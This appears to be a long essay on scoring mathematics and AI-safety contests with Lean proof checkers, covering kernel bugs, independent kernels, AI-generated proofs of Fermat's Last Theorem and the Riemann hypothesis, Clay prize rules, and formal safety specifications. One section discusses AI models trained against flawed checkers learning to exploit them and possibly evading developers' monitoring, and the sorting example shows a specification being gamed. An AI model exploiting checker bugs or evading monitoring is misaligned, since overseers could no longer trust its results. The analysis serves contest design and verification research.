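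A contest that followed the procedure would have rejected the entry at the fifth step. The list of axioms contained the standard three and a fourth whose name showed it came from native evaluation. External kernels can't confirm such an axiom because they have no access to Lean's compiler, so an organiser should forbid native evaluation even though some honest proofs use it. The developers fixed the memory problem behind the bug about three hours after the report and the remaining disagreement after five days.

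Bugs in compiled code can matter even when a proof uses no native evaluation, because the checker is itself a compiled program. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a bug from April 2026 in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A request to read the largest possible number of bytes made a size calculation overflow, so Lean set aside only 23 bytes and wrote the incoming data past the end. Corrupted memory like this could in principle change a checker's verdict, even though the error was not in the logic.

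### Kernels with proofs of their own

Testing can find bugs in a kernel but can't show that none remain, which would take a proof that the kernel is correct. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. He wrote it in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it, and had proved parts of it correct. But as of July 2026, the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

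Breitner did not want to wait. Under his supervision, Anthropic's Claude wrote another kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent. A judge now has five kernels to choose from:

| Kernel | Written in | What people or AI systems have proved about it |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Nothing comparable |
| nanoda | Rust | Nothing comparable |
| lean4lean | Lean | Parts of it are correct |
| con-leche | Lean | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory |
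| con-ron | Rust | It follows con-leche's checking algorithm |

Con-leche's consistency proof does not cover the compiler and runtime. To reduce the risk from faults in them, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the original. If a judge runs both programs, a fault in Lean's compiler will lead to a false acceptance only if something also goes wrong on the Rust side, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

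This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the official kernel could have let through a faulty consistency proof. Other kernels can recheck the same proof, which makes this less worrying. People also have to read the consistency theorem and confirm that it expresses the intended claim, as they do for any formal statement.

The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals (very large infinities) is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that the two systems also establish exactly the same statements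 of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of them. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Collatz conjecture can both be stated in second-order arithmetic.

In his assessment of Lean, Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates between type theory and set theory. He thinks it gives "some reassurance" to mathematicians used to set theory. That reassurance concerns Lean's logic, whereas the bugs of 2026 were in software and revealed no contradiction in the logic.

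The extra protection doesn't make checking slower. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What it costs to check a very large proof

Buzzard needed 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. About 2.5 million of the proof's 13 million lines are automatically generated boilerplate.

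Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that people at Anthropic wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and that Comparator confirmed it matches Mathlib's version. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and it also passed nanoda. Computers therefore did almost all the work of judging it, which leaves a judge very little to read.

Most of that computation seems to go into compiling the source rather than running the kernel. At con-leche's speed on Mathlib, the kernel would need about nine minutes for the Fermat proof, just under the 10 minutes that the Grand Challenge allowed for an olympiad proof. This estimate is rough because some lines take far more work than others. De Moura also warns that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects this large, and one repository already exceeds 50 million lines. He wants more compact export files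 and kernels that can check a large project in stages.

An organiser can keep checking manageable by announcing the judging machine and a time limit in advance. Otherwise an entrant could submit a proof so large that it is practically impossible to check. The organiser should also supply the machine, because it is awkward to have to trust a claimant's computer when money depends on the result. Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof on a machine that Anthropic lent him, though nobody has suggested that anything was wrong with that machine.

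### Is the scoring still unambiguous?

Opinions differ on how hard AI entrants will try to defeat the checker. AI developers often train models by rewarding output that passes an automatic test. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* argues that models trained this way against a flawed proof checker will learn to exploit its flaws, and it offers a public wager on this. It also warns that a model able to defeat both the kernel and its developers' monitoring could probably deceive many people. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

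A contest must prepare for attempts to exploit the proof checker in either case, since a human entrant can ask for an exploit. An organiser who had paid out automatically on 26 July, relying on the official kernel and the old version of nanoda, would have paid for a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture because of an unambiguous but wrong score.

Once Gopinathan had isolated the bug, though, anyone could easily confirm the mistake without judging the mathematics, by running the corrected kernel and seeing it reject the proof. No such test can settle whether a written solution deserves five points or six. An organiser can make rechecking possible by keeping each exported proof, publishing the versions of all the kernels used, and delaying payment while others recheck the entry. The rules should also say that an entry loses its score if a corrected kernel later rejects it.

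Kumar's proof attracted attention because the Collatz conjecture is famous. A false proof of one minor lemma among thousands in a benchmark might go unnoticed for much longer. An organiser could guard against this by including some statements known to be false. These have no valid proof, so if the checker accepts a proof of one, there is a bug.

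## Deciding what a passed check earns: the Riemann hypothesis and the Clay prize

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The Lean community had confirmed it by the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof since 2000, but it has not awarded the prize, and its current rules don't allow an award before December 2028.

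Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers counted 175,187 files in the archive, with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge chose not to publish. At 10 minutes a page, one person would need about 20 years of full-time work to read it. Alpöge wrote that he himself had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

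### The statement was already in Mathlib

For complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, the zeta function ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. It extends in exactly one way to a differentiable function on all complex numbers except s = 1. This extension is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

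Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Mathlib's formal statement. Slightly rewritten, it is:

```
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (∀ k : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Without the second condition the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0. The third condition is unnecessary because Mathlib's definition gives the zeta function a nonzero default value at 1, about −0.98, but including the condition saves readers from having to work that out.

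The definition of `riemannZeta` is harder to check, because Mathlib constructs the function from an integral instead of the sum. But a reader doesn't have to follow the construction. *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*, the contribution that added the formal statement to Mathlib, also added proofs that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1 and that it equals the usual sum when the real part of s is greater than 1. Only one function has both properties, so these theorems show that the definition is right.

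Loeffler and Stoll published the statement in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before Alpöge's release. Their project also used Mathlib's theory of L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Deriving a known theorem this way is further evidence that the definitions work as intended.

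A judge of Alpöge's proof therefore had to read only one short statement, in a library that experts had already reviewed, rather than the thousands of lines of new definitions that some claimants supply. The statement predated the proof, so its writers could not have adjusted it to fit.

Alpöge's release also contains theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, the functions that govern primes in arithmetic progressions. The release supplies its own statements for these theorems, and they need more care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an anonymous clause-by-clause reading, points to a strict inequality that excludes zeros with real part 0. If the inequality weren't strict, the theorem would be false, because one of these functions is ζ(s) multiplied by 1 − 2⁻ˢ, and the extra factor is zero at infinitely many points with real part 0. The name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" is also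 ambiguous. Many mathematicians use it for a much larger family of functions, but as Sutherland notes, the release covers only Dirichlet L-functions.

### The first day of checks

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the stated theorem, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

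Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began running the checks on the day of the release, with help from Claude Code. By 22:05 UTC that evening he had these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
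| Replay every module through the official kernel | No rejections |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted, in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Run lean4lean on every module | Accepted; five modules needed a higher step limit |
| Compare the five theorems with a separate challenge file | All five match |

Anthropic makes Claude Code and employs Alpöge, so it matters that other people repeated the work. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced on 21 November that they had "full confidence" in the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. The community had also written its own file containing only Mathlib's statement of the theorem, and two independent tools, Comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge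 had proved that statement.

According to Maier, the official kernel was still checking the exported proof on the morning of 22 November, as was the official Comparator run that Buzzard was waiting for. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean release had given no verdict because they did not support one of the data types in the proof. Sutherland says this is not a rejection, and the newest version of con-leche accepted the proof.

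The date a contest paid would therefore have depended on its exact rule. A contest that required two independent kernels and a matching statement would have had a winner on the evening of 20 November, while one that required a complete run of the official Comparator would have had to wait until the 22nd at the earliest. An organiser should name the checkers and their versions in advance, and say what happens if one of them declines an entry or runs out of time.

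### The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules

Passing all these checks does not meet any of the institute's conditions by itself. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a text that its board approved in 2018, sets four conditions for a prize:

- A qualifying outlet has published the solution. This normally means a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute.
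- At least two years have passed since then.
- The solution has achieved general acceptance in the global mathematics community.
- It satisfactorily answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

The institute judges whether mathematicians have accepted a solution by looking at things such as articles, conferences and awards that discuss or recognise it. If it then decides to look further, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. It doesn't take submissions or explain its decisions.

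A Lean archive on a personal website is not a refereed publication. But the institute may relax its requirements for where a solution is published if experts advise that the solution is likely to be correct, and a passed check is very good evidence of that. Under earlier rules, the institute offered Grigori Perelman the prize for his proof of the Poincaré conjecture even though he never submitted it to a journal. A passed check could help with the first condition, but the two-year wait and the need for general acceptance would remain.

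The word "understanding" doesn't appear in these rules. In principle, mathematicians could generally accept a proof that none of them understood. According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted on the day of the release that this would probably happen. The Clay Mathematics Institute addressed the point on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). The update calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledges that the rules were written when formal verification was far less developed, but maintains that their principles are still valid and that these concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

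The institute can read its rules this way because it alone has the authority to interpret and change them. But someone who read only the 2018 text could reasonably have thought that acceptance was enough, however it came about.

### The case for paying on a passed check

Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually need months to look for mistakes in an ordinary proof of a significant result. A kernel makes most of that wait unnecessary. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

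On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof, so people could read it but couldn't rely on it.

A correct proof is also useful before anyone understands it. Thousands of published results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption. Volunteers have already combined Alpöge's code with an existing formalisation to prove Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors.

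Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea that one person should be able to understand a whole proof. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that standards of understanding, and even of valid proof, have changed over time. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, and no individual can absorb all of it. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, as it sometimes does for human work. His argument implies that a proof can be recognized before it is explained, though he was not writing about prize money.

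Another argument is fairness to entrants. Anyone with the exported file and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check in a few minutes. An entrant can't verify general acceptance this way, because it depends on how other people choose to spend their time and on deliberations that the Clay institute keeps confidential for 50 years.

### The case for waiting

The main argument for waiting is that the problems were valuable for more than their answers. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that famous problems had been used to measure understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insights, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy"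 for understanding, and argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using problems as a benchmark.

This is a failure of specification adequacy, which is rare in pure mathematics. The Clay institute wanted deeper understanding, and its specification was a list of problems. While only people could solve them, a solution reliably brought understanding. Alpöge's proof meets the specification exactly but doesn't bring the understanding the institute wanted, just as train doors that never open satisfy a rule against opening while the train is moving but don't let passengers on or off.

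One of the signatories, Terence Tao, had made a more specific argument a week earlier, using the Navier–Stokes equations as an example (Tao, 2026). He argued that engineers already know from experience what their simulations can do, so solving the prize problem would hardly change weather forecasting. Most of the benefit would come from the methods developed along the way, and he feared that a mainly AI-generated solution could contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. This argument is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis because so many results depend on the answer.

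On 20 November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. All three relied heavily on AI and had Lean proofs, so a contest scored by a proof checker would give them the same mark. Tao ranked first a human-readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations for fluid flow can blow up. A similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations was second because its general strategy was clear but its paper still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof was last because it existed only in Lean.

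Other critics disagree about what a prover must provide beyond a checked proof. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, argues in *This is normal bad work* (2026) that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain what they did and which steps are new. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something shareable and intelligible that gives people insight, which excludes the Lean code. Their definition may suit a journal or a prize committee, but it doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

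Even an organiser who cares only about correctness and credit has a practical reason to wait. The Clay rules call for special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier insights, and the institute may include the people who had those insights in the award. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) recounts that Perelman declined his prize partly because the institute had not included Richard Hamilton. Alpöge's argument derives from a method of Sergei Stepanov's, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. Nobody can say who else's ideas the argument depends on until someone can explain all of it.

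That may not take long. Alpöge expects that people will greatly simplify the argument, and he plans a proper paper and talks. The number theorist Jack Thorne has already spoken about the proof to an overflowing lecture theatre in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### What to announce before the contest

The two sides agree that the proof is correct but disagree about what a prize should reward, and a better checker cannot resolve that. An organiser has to decide whether the prize rewards only correctness, and announce the decision before anyone enters.

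If correctness is enough, the rules can promise payment once named checkers accept a proof of a published statement. This suits a problem whose answer is useful in itself. If the organiser also wants understanding, it could split the money, with a fixed share for the first proof that passes and the rest for the first satisfactory explanation. The second share could be open to people who had no part in the proof, so Nguyen's village would be paid for its work. Awarding it would again require human judges, with the cost and uncertainty that a proof checker avoids. Because the 250,000-page draft would meet a requirement for a written proof, the rules would also need a page limit and a test, such as whether independent experts can present the main steps and answer questions about them.

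Another option is to choose a task where an answer alone is worth little. In October, *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposed such a task, with the stated aim of using AI to increase human understanding. The task starts from the tenth discriminant problem, which mathematicians settled in the 1960s, and uses it to explore newer arguments about zeros of L-functions.

The choice matters more as AI improves. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, developers will be able to meet almost any mechanical criterion an organiser sets, even if it doesn't capture what the organiser wanted.

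The rules should also specify who can win. The Clay rules provide for an award to one person or several solvers, and they don't mention AI. According to Busan Ilbo's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026), the BBC reported on 2 December that the institute was struggling to decide who should receive the Riemann money. OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize for its Navier–Stokes result, which took its agents 88 hours. Daily Baltic gives an estimate of at least $10 million for the computing and electricity, at least ten times the prize.

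## Turning a safety guarantee into a statement that can be checked

Before anyone can enter a contest for provably safe AI systems, the organiser has to write a formal statement of what the systems must do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe what such a statement needs. They argue that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee, which has three parts:

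- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. The evidence can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

The definition adds two conditions. The specification should reflect the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should if possible include too many possible effects rather than too few.

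Two of the three parts have counterparts in a mathematics contest. The safety specification corresponds to the formal statement of a problem, and the verifier to the proof checker. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 to 10. A proof that failure is impossible in the world model reaches level 9, and only a proof short enough for people to read and check ranks higher.

The world model in a safety guarantee has no counterpart in formal mathematics. An olympiad problem may describe a snail crossing a board, but the problem's rules define how the snail moves, so they cannot be wrong about it. A claim about a car or a chatbot concerns real roads and real people, and the organiser's description of them may be wrong.

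A safety guarantee has roughly the form `∀ w ∈ W, Safe (run system w)`, where W is the set of situations the world model allows and `run system w` is what happens when the system operates in situation w. The kernel takes W as a premise, so a proof of this formula doesn't cover situations outside W.

Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications that relate a system's inputs to its outputs from those that relate its inputs to outcomes in the world. Only the second kind needs a world model (W). The four claims below are ordered from purely mathematical to almost entirely about the world.

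### A sorting function

A specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers only has to relate its output to its input. Suppose an organiser asks just that the output be in increasing order. An entrant could submit this:

```
def Sorts (f : List ℕ → List ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

theorem empty_sorts : Sorts (fun _ => []) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The submitted function returns an empty list for every input. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is valid. The organiser has to add that the output is a rearrangement of the input:

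```
def SortsProperly (f : List ℕ → List ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f l).Perm l
```

*Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a sorting algorithm by the same two conditions in the proof assistant Rocq. The rearrangement condition needs careful wording. For lists without repeated numbers, the paper describes a simple test that checks whether every number in one list also occurs in the other. If an organiser applied that test to all lists, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass. Lean's `Perm` avoids this because it requires each number to occur equally often in both lists.

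For natural numbers, the two conditions determine the output completely, since every list has exactly one sorted rearrangement. But two programs with the same output can differ in other ways. One might try every rearrangement until it finds a sorted one. A list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so at a billion per second this could take 77 years. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) defines a specification as a proposition about only the input and output, and leaves matters such as memory use to specifications for particular programming languages.

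An organiser can limit running time by counting steps, for example by allowing at most n² comparisons for a list of n numbers. A limit in seconds is harder to prove because it depends on the computer, so an entrant would need a model of the hardware, which is a small world model.

For other kinds of data, a sorting specification may allow more than one result. Suppose a hospital sorts its patients by urgency. If two are equally urgent, either order satisfies the specification, although the hospital may want to keep them in order of arrival. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language built around specifications. To show that its sorting function always gives the same result, the implementer has to prove that no two different items can tie. Whole numbers meet this condition, and the language's verifier flags the problem for types of data that don't.

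A kernel can therefore score a contest to write a sorting program as cleanly as it scores an olympiad, once someone has decided what to include in the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 tasks in which an AI model receives a formal specification and must return a program with a proof that it meets the specification. Models in 2025 solved 27% of the Lean tasks and 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier finds much of the proof automatically. The team inspected a sample by hand and found that a handful of the specifications had trivial solutions.

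### A bound on a neural network's accuracy

Contests already use machines to score claims about neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual contest for verification tools. The organisers use standard file formats for the networks and the specifications, and an automatic system runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. Participants must fix their tools' settings before they see the final test problems. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of benchmarks.

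Most proofs about neural networks concern local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the answer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried instead to prove a bound on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one layer with one attention head, the component that sets how much weight each number gets.

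The network has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy. The average accuracy was 99.92%. This method is infeasible for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 fragments.

A compact proof uses knowledge of how the network works to cover many inputs at once. The networks studied give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy what they attend to. Attention takes a weighted average, so the network's behaviour on a mixed input follows from its behaviour on simpler ones. For example, suppose the input is 9, 4, 7, 2. If the network answers 9 for every input that ends in 2, contains a 9 and includes at most one other number, either 4 or 7 (such as 9, 4, 4, 2 or 7, 9, 9, 2), then it must also answer 9 for the original input.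 The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power or more.

| Proof | Method | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs the network on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
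| Sub-cubic | Also groups all sufficiently small numbers into one worst case | 70.2% | 2 million |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shorter proofs guarantee much lower accuracy. They replace parts of the network with simpler approximations, and because the team couldn't show that the remaining errors cancel out, it had to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Some of the 102 strategies the team tried guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero.

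The length of a proof would matter in a contest. Each of these proofs consists of a general theorem that a certain calculation never overestimates a network's accuracy, and a record of that calculation for the network's actual weights. If the organiser forbids native evaluation, as a careful one should, the kernel must go through the whole calculation itself.

Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. The network has only 3,481 possible inputs, but earlier work had failed to explain one of its components. The paper shows that this component approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve, and uses this to bound the component's error without trying every input.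 *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks trained to combine two permutations of five objects, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. Its check ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

To write these proofs, people had to work out how each network functions. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate such proofs automatically and applies the idea to a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The method gave meaningful bounds within individual layers but none for the whole model. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described this line of work as limited to small models.

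Even when the bound is tight, a guaranteed accuracy of 95.31% allows up to 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof needn't identify them. That many errors may be acceptable if only average performance matters, but if one wrong answer could be catastrophic, the organiser needs a statement about every input.

Somebody also has to confirm that the network in the proof is the one that people will run. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the two can differ. Developers often convert a network to another file format before verifying it, and the conversion can change what it computes. Many proofs treat numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. A certificate can also be valid for a network that pads short inputs differently from the deployed one. TorchLean reduces these risks by using one Lean definition of the network both to run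 it and to prove theorems about it, but the proof does not cover the fast routines for graphics processors.

### A braking controller

A car that brakes from speed v with constant deceleration a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/2a. At 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres. Suppose the specification requires it to stop within 30:

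```
theorem stops_in_time (v a : ℝ) (hv : 0 ≤ v) (hv' : v ≤ 20) (ha : 8 ≤ a) :
    v ^ 2 / (2 * a) ≤ 30 := by
  rw [div_le_iff₀ (by linarith)]
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg hv (sub_nonneg.mpr hv')]
```

On a wet road, the brakes may slow the car at only 4 m/s², and it then needs 50 metres to stop. The proof is still valid and Lean still accepts it, but the assumption `ha` is false on that road, so the theorem no longer applies to the car.

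The formula is also part of the world model, and it leaves out the time before the brakes take hold. With a delay of half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before braking and needs 35 metres to stop, even on a dry road. A reviewer who tested only the assumptions listed in the theorem would miss this, because none of them covers the delay.

An organiser can make the assumptions more cautious. If the car might brake at only 4 m/s² and must still stop within 30 metres, its speed can't exceed about 15.5 m/s. If it might have to brake on ice at 1 m/s², the limit falls to about 7.7 m/s. The guarantee then holds on more roads, but the car becomes less useful.

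Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a less burdensome approach in their own driving example. Their world model includes the weather, the time of day and other road users, and the car checks as it drives whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system with fewer safety requirements and weaker assumptions takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. In the braking example, a sensor could detect a wet road and slow the car down before any obstacle appears. The guarantee would then also assume that the sensor detects the water in time.

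They also show how to account for an unreliable world model. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each of n steps, a guarantee proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/10,000 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90%. A kernel can check the arithmetic, but the value of ε has to come from evidence about real roads. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) cautions that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. A model could predict almost every stop correctly and still be wrong on the few wet days that matter for safety.

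An experiment with computer games gives a measured example of valid proofs in a faulty world model. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an AI system work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. The system wrote the rules in Lean and tried to prove that certain levels couldn't be won within a given budget. The researchers had made two levels impossible by setting the budget one unit below the minimum needed to win, which was 19 on one level and 36 on the other.

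The system produced valid Lean proofs of impossibility in all six runs, but in two of them the minimum cost it proved was too high (20 instead of 19, and 47 instead of 36). In the first case, it hadn't learned one of the ways to collect fuel. In the second, it attributed a failed shot to limited range when the terrain was responsible. The levels were still impossible on the budgets given, but someone who relied on the second proof would have wrongly concluded that a budget of 40 was also too small.

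Pan and colleagues could detect these errors because they had the game's program and could search every relevant possibility, which nobody can do for real roads. They also used the program to show that five of the six impossibility proofs carry over to the real game.

A proof can still help people find a bad assumption. The team planted a false rule in a correct model of one level and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a case where the model and the game disagreed. Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs, and in 29 when it also received a list of the rules that the proof used. A judge can likewise use a safety proof to decide which assumptions to test first.

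An organiser who wants unambiguous scores could run the contest in a published simulator. The world model would then be part of the problem statement, and the organiser could use a proof assistant's kernel to check the entries and determine the winner. A win would show that the controller is safe in the simulator. Engineers would still have to measure real brakes, tyres and roads before anyone relied on the controller.

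### "This AI system causes no serious harm"

This claim is closer to what the public would want from a safety prize. It seems to have the right form for a theorem, since it covers every situation in some world model. But several of its words have no agreed formal definition.

Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases. Suppose a medical AI recommends a drug that saves a patient's life but damages their hearing, when another drug would have saved both. The patient is better off than with no treatment but worse off than with the other drug, so whether the AI harmed them depends on which alternative is used for comparison. An organiser could adopt one of the formal definitions of harm that researchers have proposed. A kernel would then apply it consistently, but people would have to judge whether it was the right one.

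The word "causes" is just as difficult to define. Suppose a chatbot explains some chemistry and a user uses it to poison someone. A simple test of causation asks whether the poisoning would have happened without the chatbot. If the user would otherwise have found the same explanation in a library, the poisoning would have happened anyway, so by this test the chatbot did not cause it. Many people would reject that conclusion.

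"Serious" requires a threshold, and "no" is probably too strict for a system with a billion users. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one alternative, a limit on how many events of a given size may occur per year. A proof-checking kernel can work with numbers like these, but society has to choose them. The organiser also has to define what "this AI system" includes. If it covers only the model's weights, the proof doesn't cover the tools the model can use. If the developer updates the weights next month, the old proof may not apply to the new version.

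The world model would have to include people. Since nobody can predict them precisely, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. This could work for pedestrians, whose speed is limited. For a chatbot, it is hard to decide which behaviours to include. If the range includes everything a person might do after reading a reply, almost any reply could lead to harm, and only a chatbot that never answers would pass. A narrower range depends on a claim about psychology that no proof checker can confirm.

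Another option is to use a neural network to supply the missing definition. The specification could require that a trained classifier never rates the chatbot's replies as harmful. The claim would then be about two networks, and a kernel could in principle check a proof of it if such proofs ever became short enough. But a judge couldn't assess this definition of harm by reading it, as they can with Mathlib's definition of an even number, because it would consist of the classifier's weights. The classifier's ratings may also stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for them.

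Claims about the world can be easier to specify than claims about software. A collision is easier to define than correct recognition of a pedestrian by a car's camera system, so a specification for the whole car can be simpler than one for its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues also list narrower guarantees that seem within reach, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that can't produce certain pathogens.

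A kernel could check a proof that the synthesiser's control software rejects every sequence on a published list. Biologists would have to judge whether the list is complete and whether someone could order harmless-looking fragments and join them afterwards.

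## Testing whether a safety specification is adequate

Any specification that people write may have gaps, including the list of forbidden DNA sequences. A specification is too loose if an unacceptable system can meet it, and too strict if an acceptable one can't. In a safety contest, looseness is the more dangerous fault because a winner has no reason to report it, whereas entrants will complain about a specification that nobody can meet.

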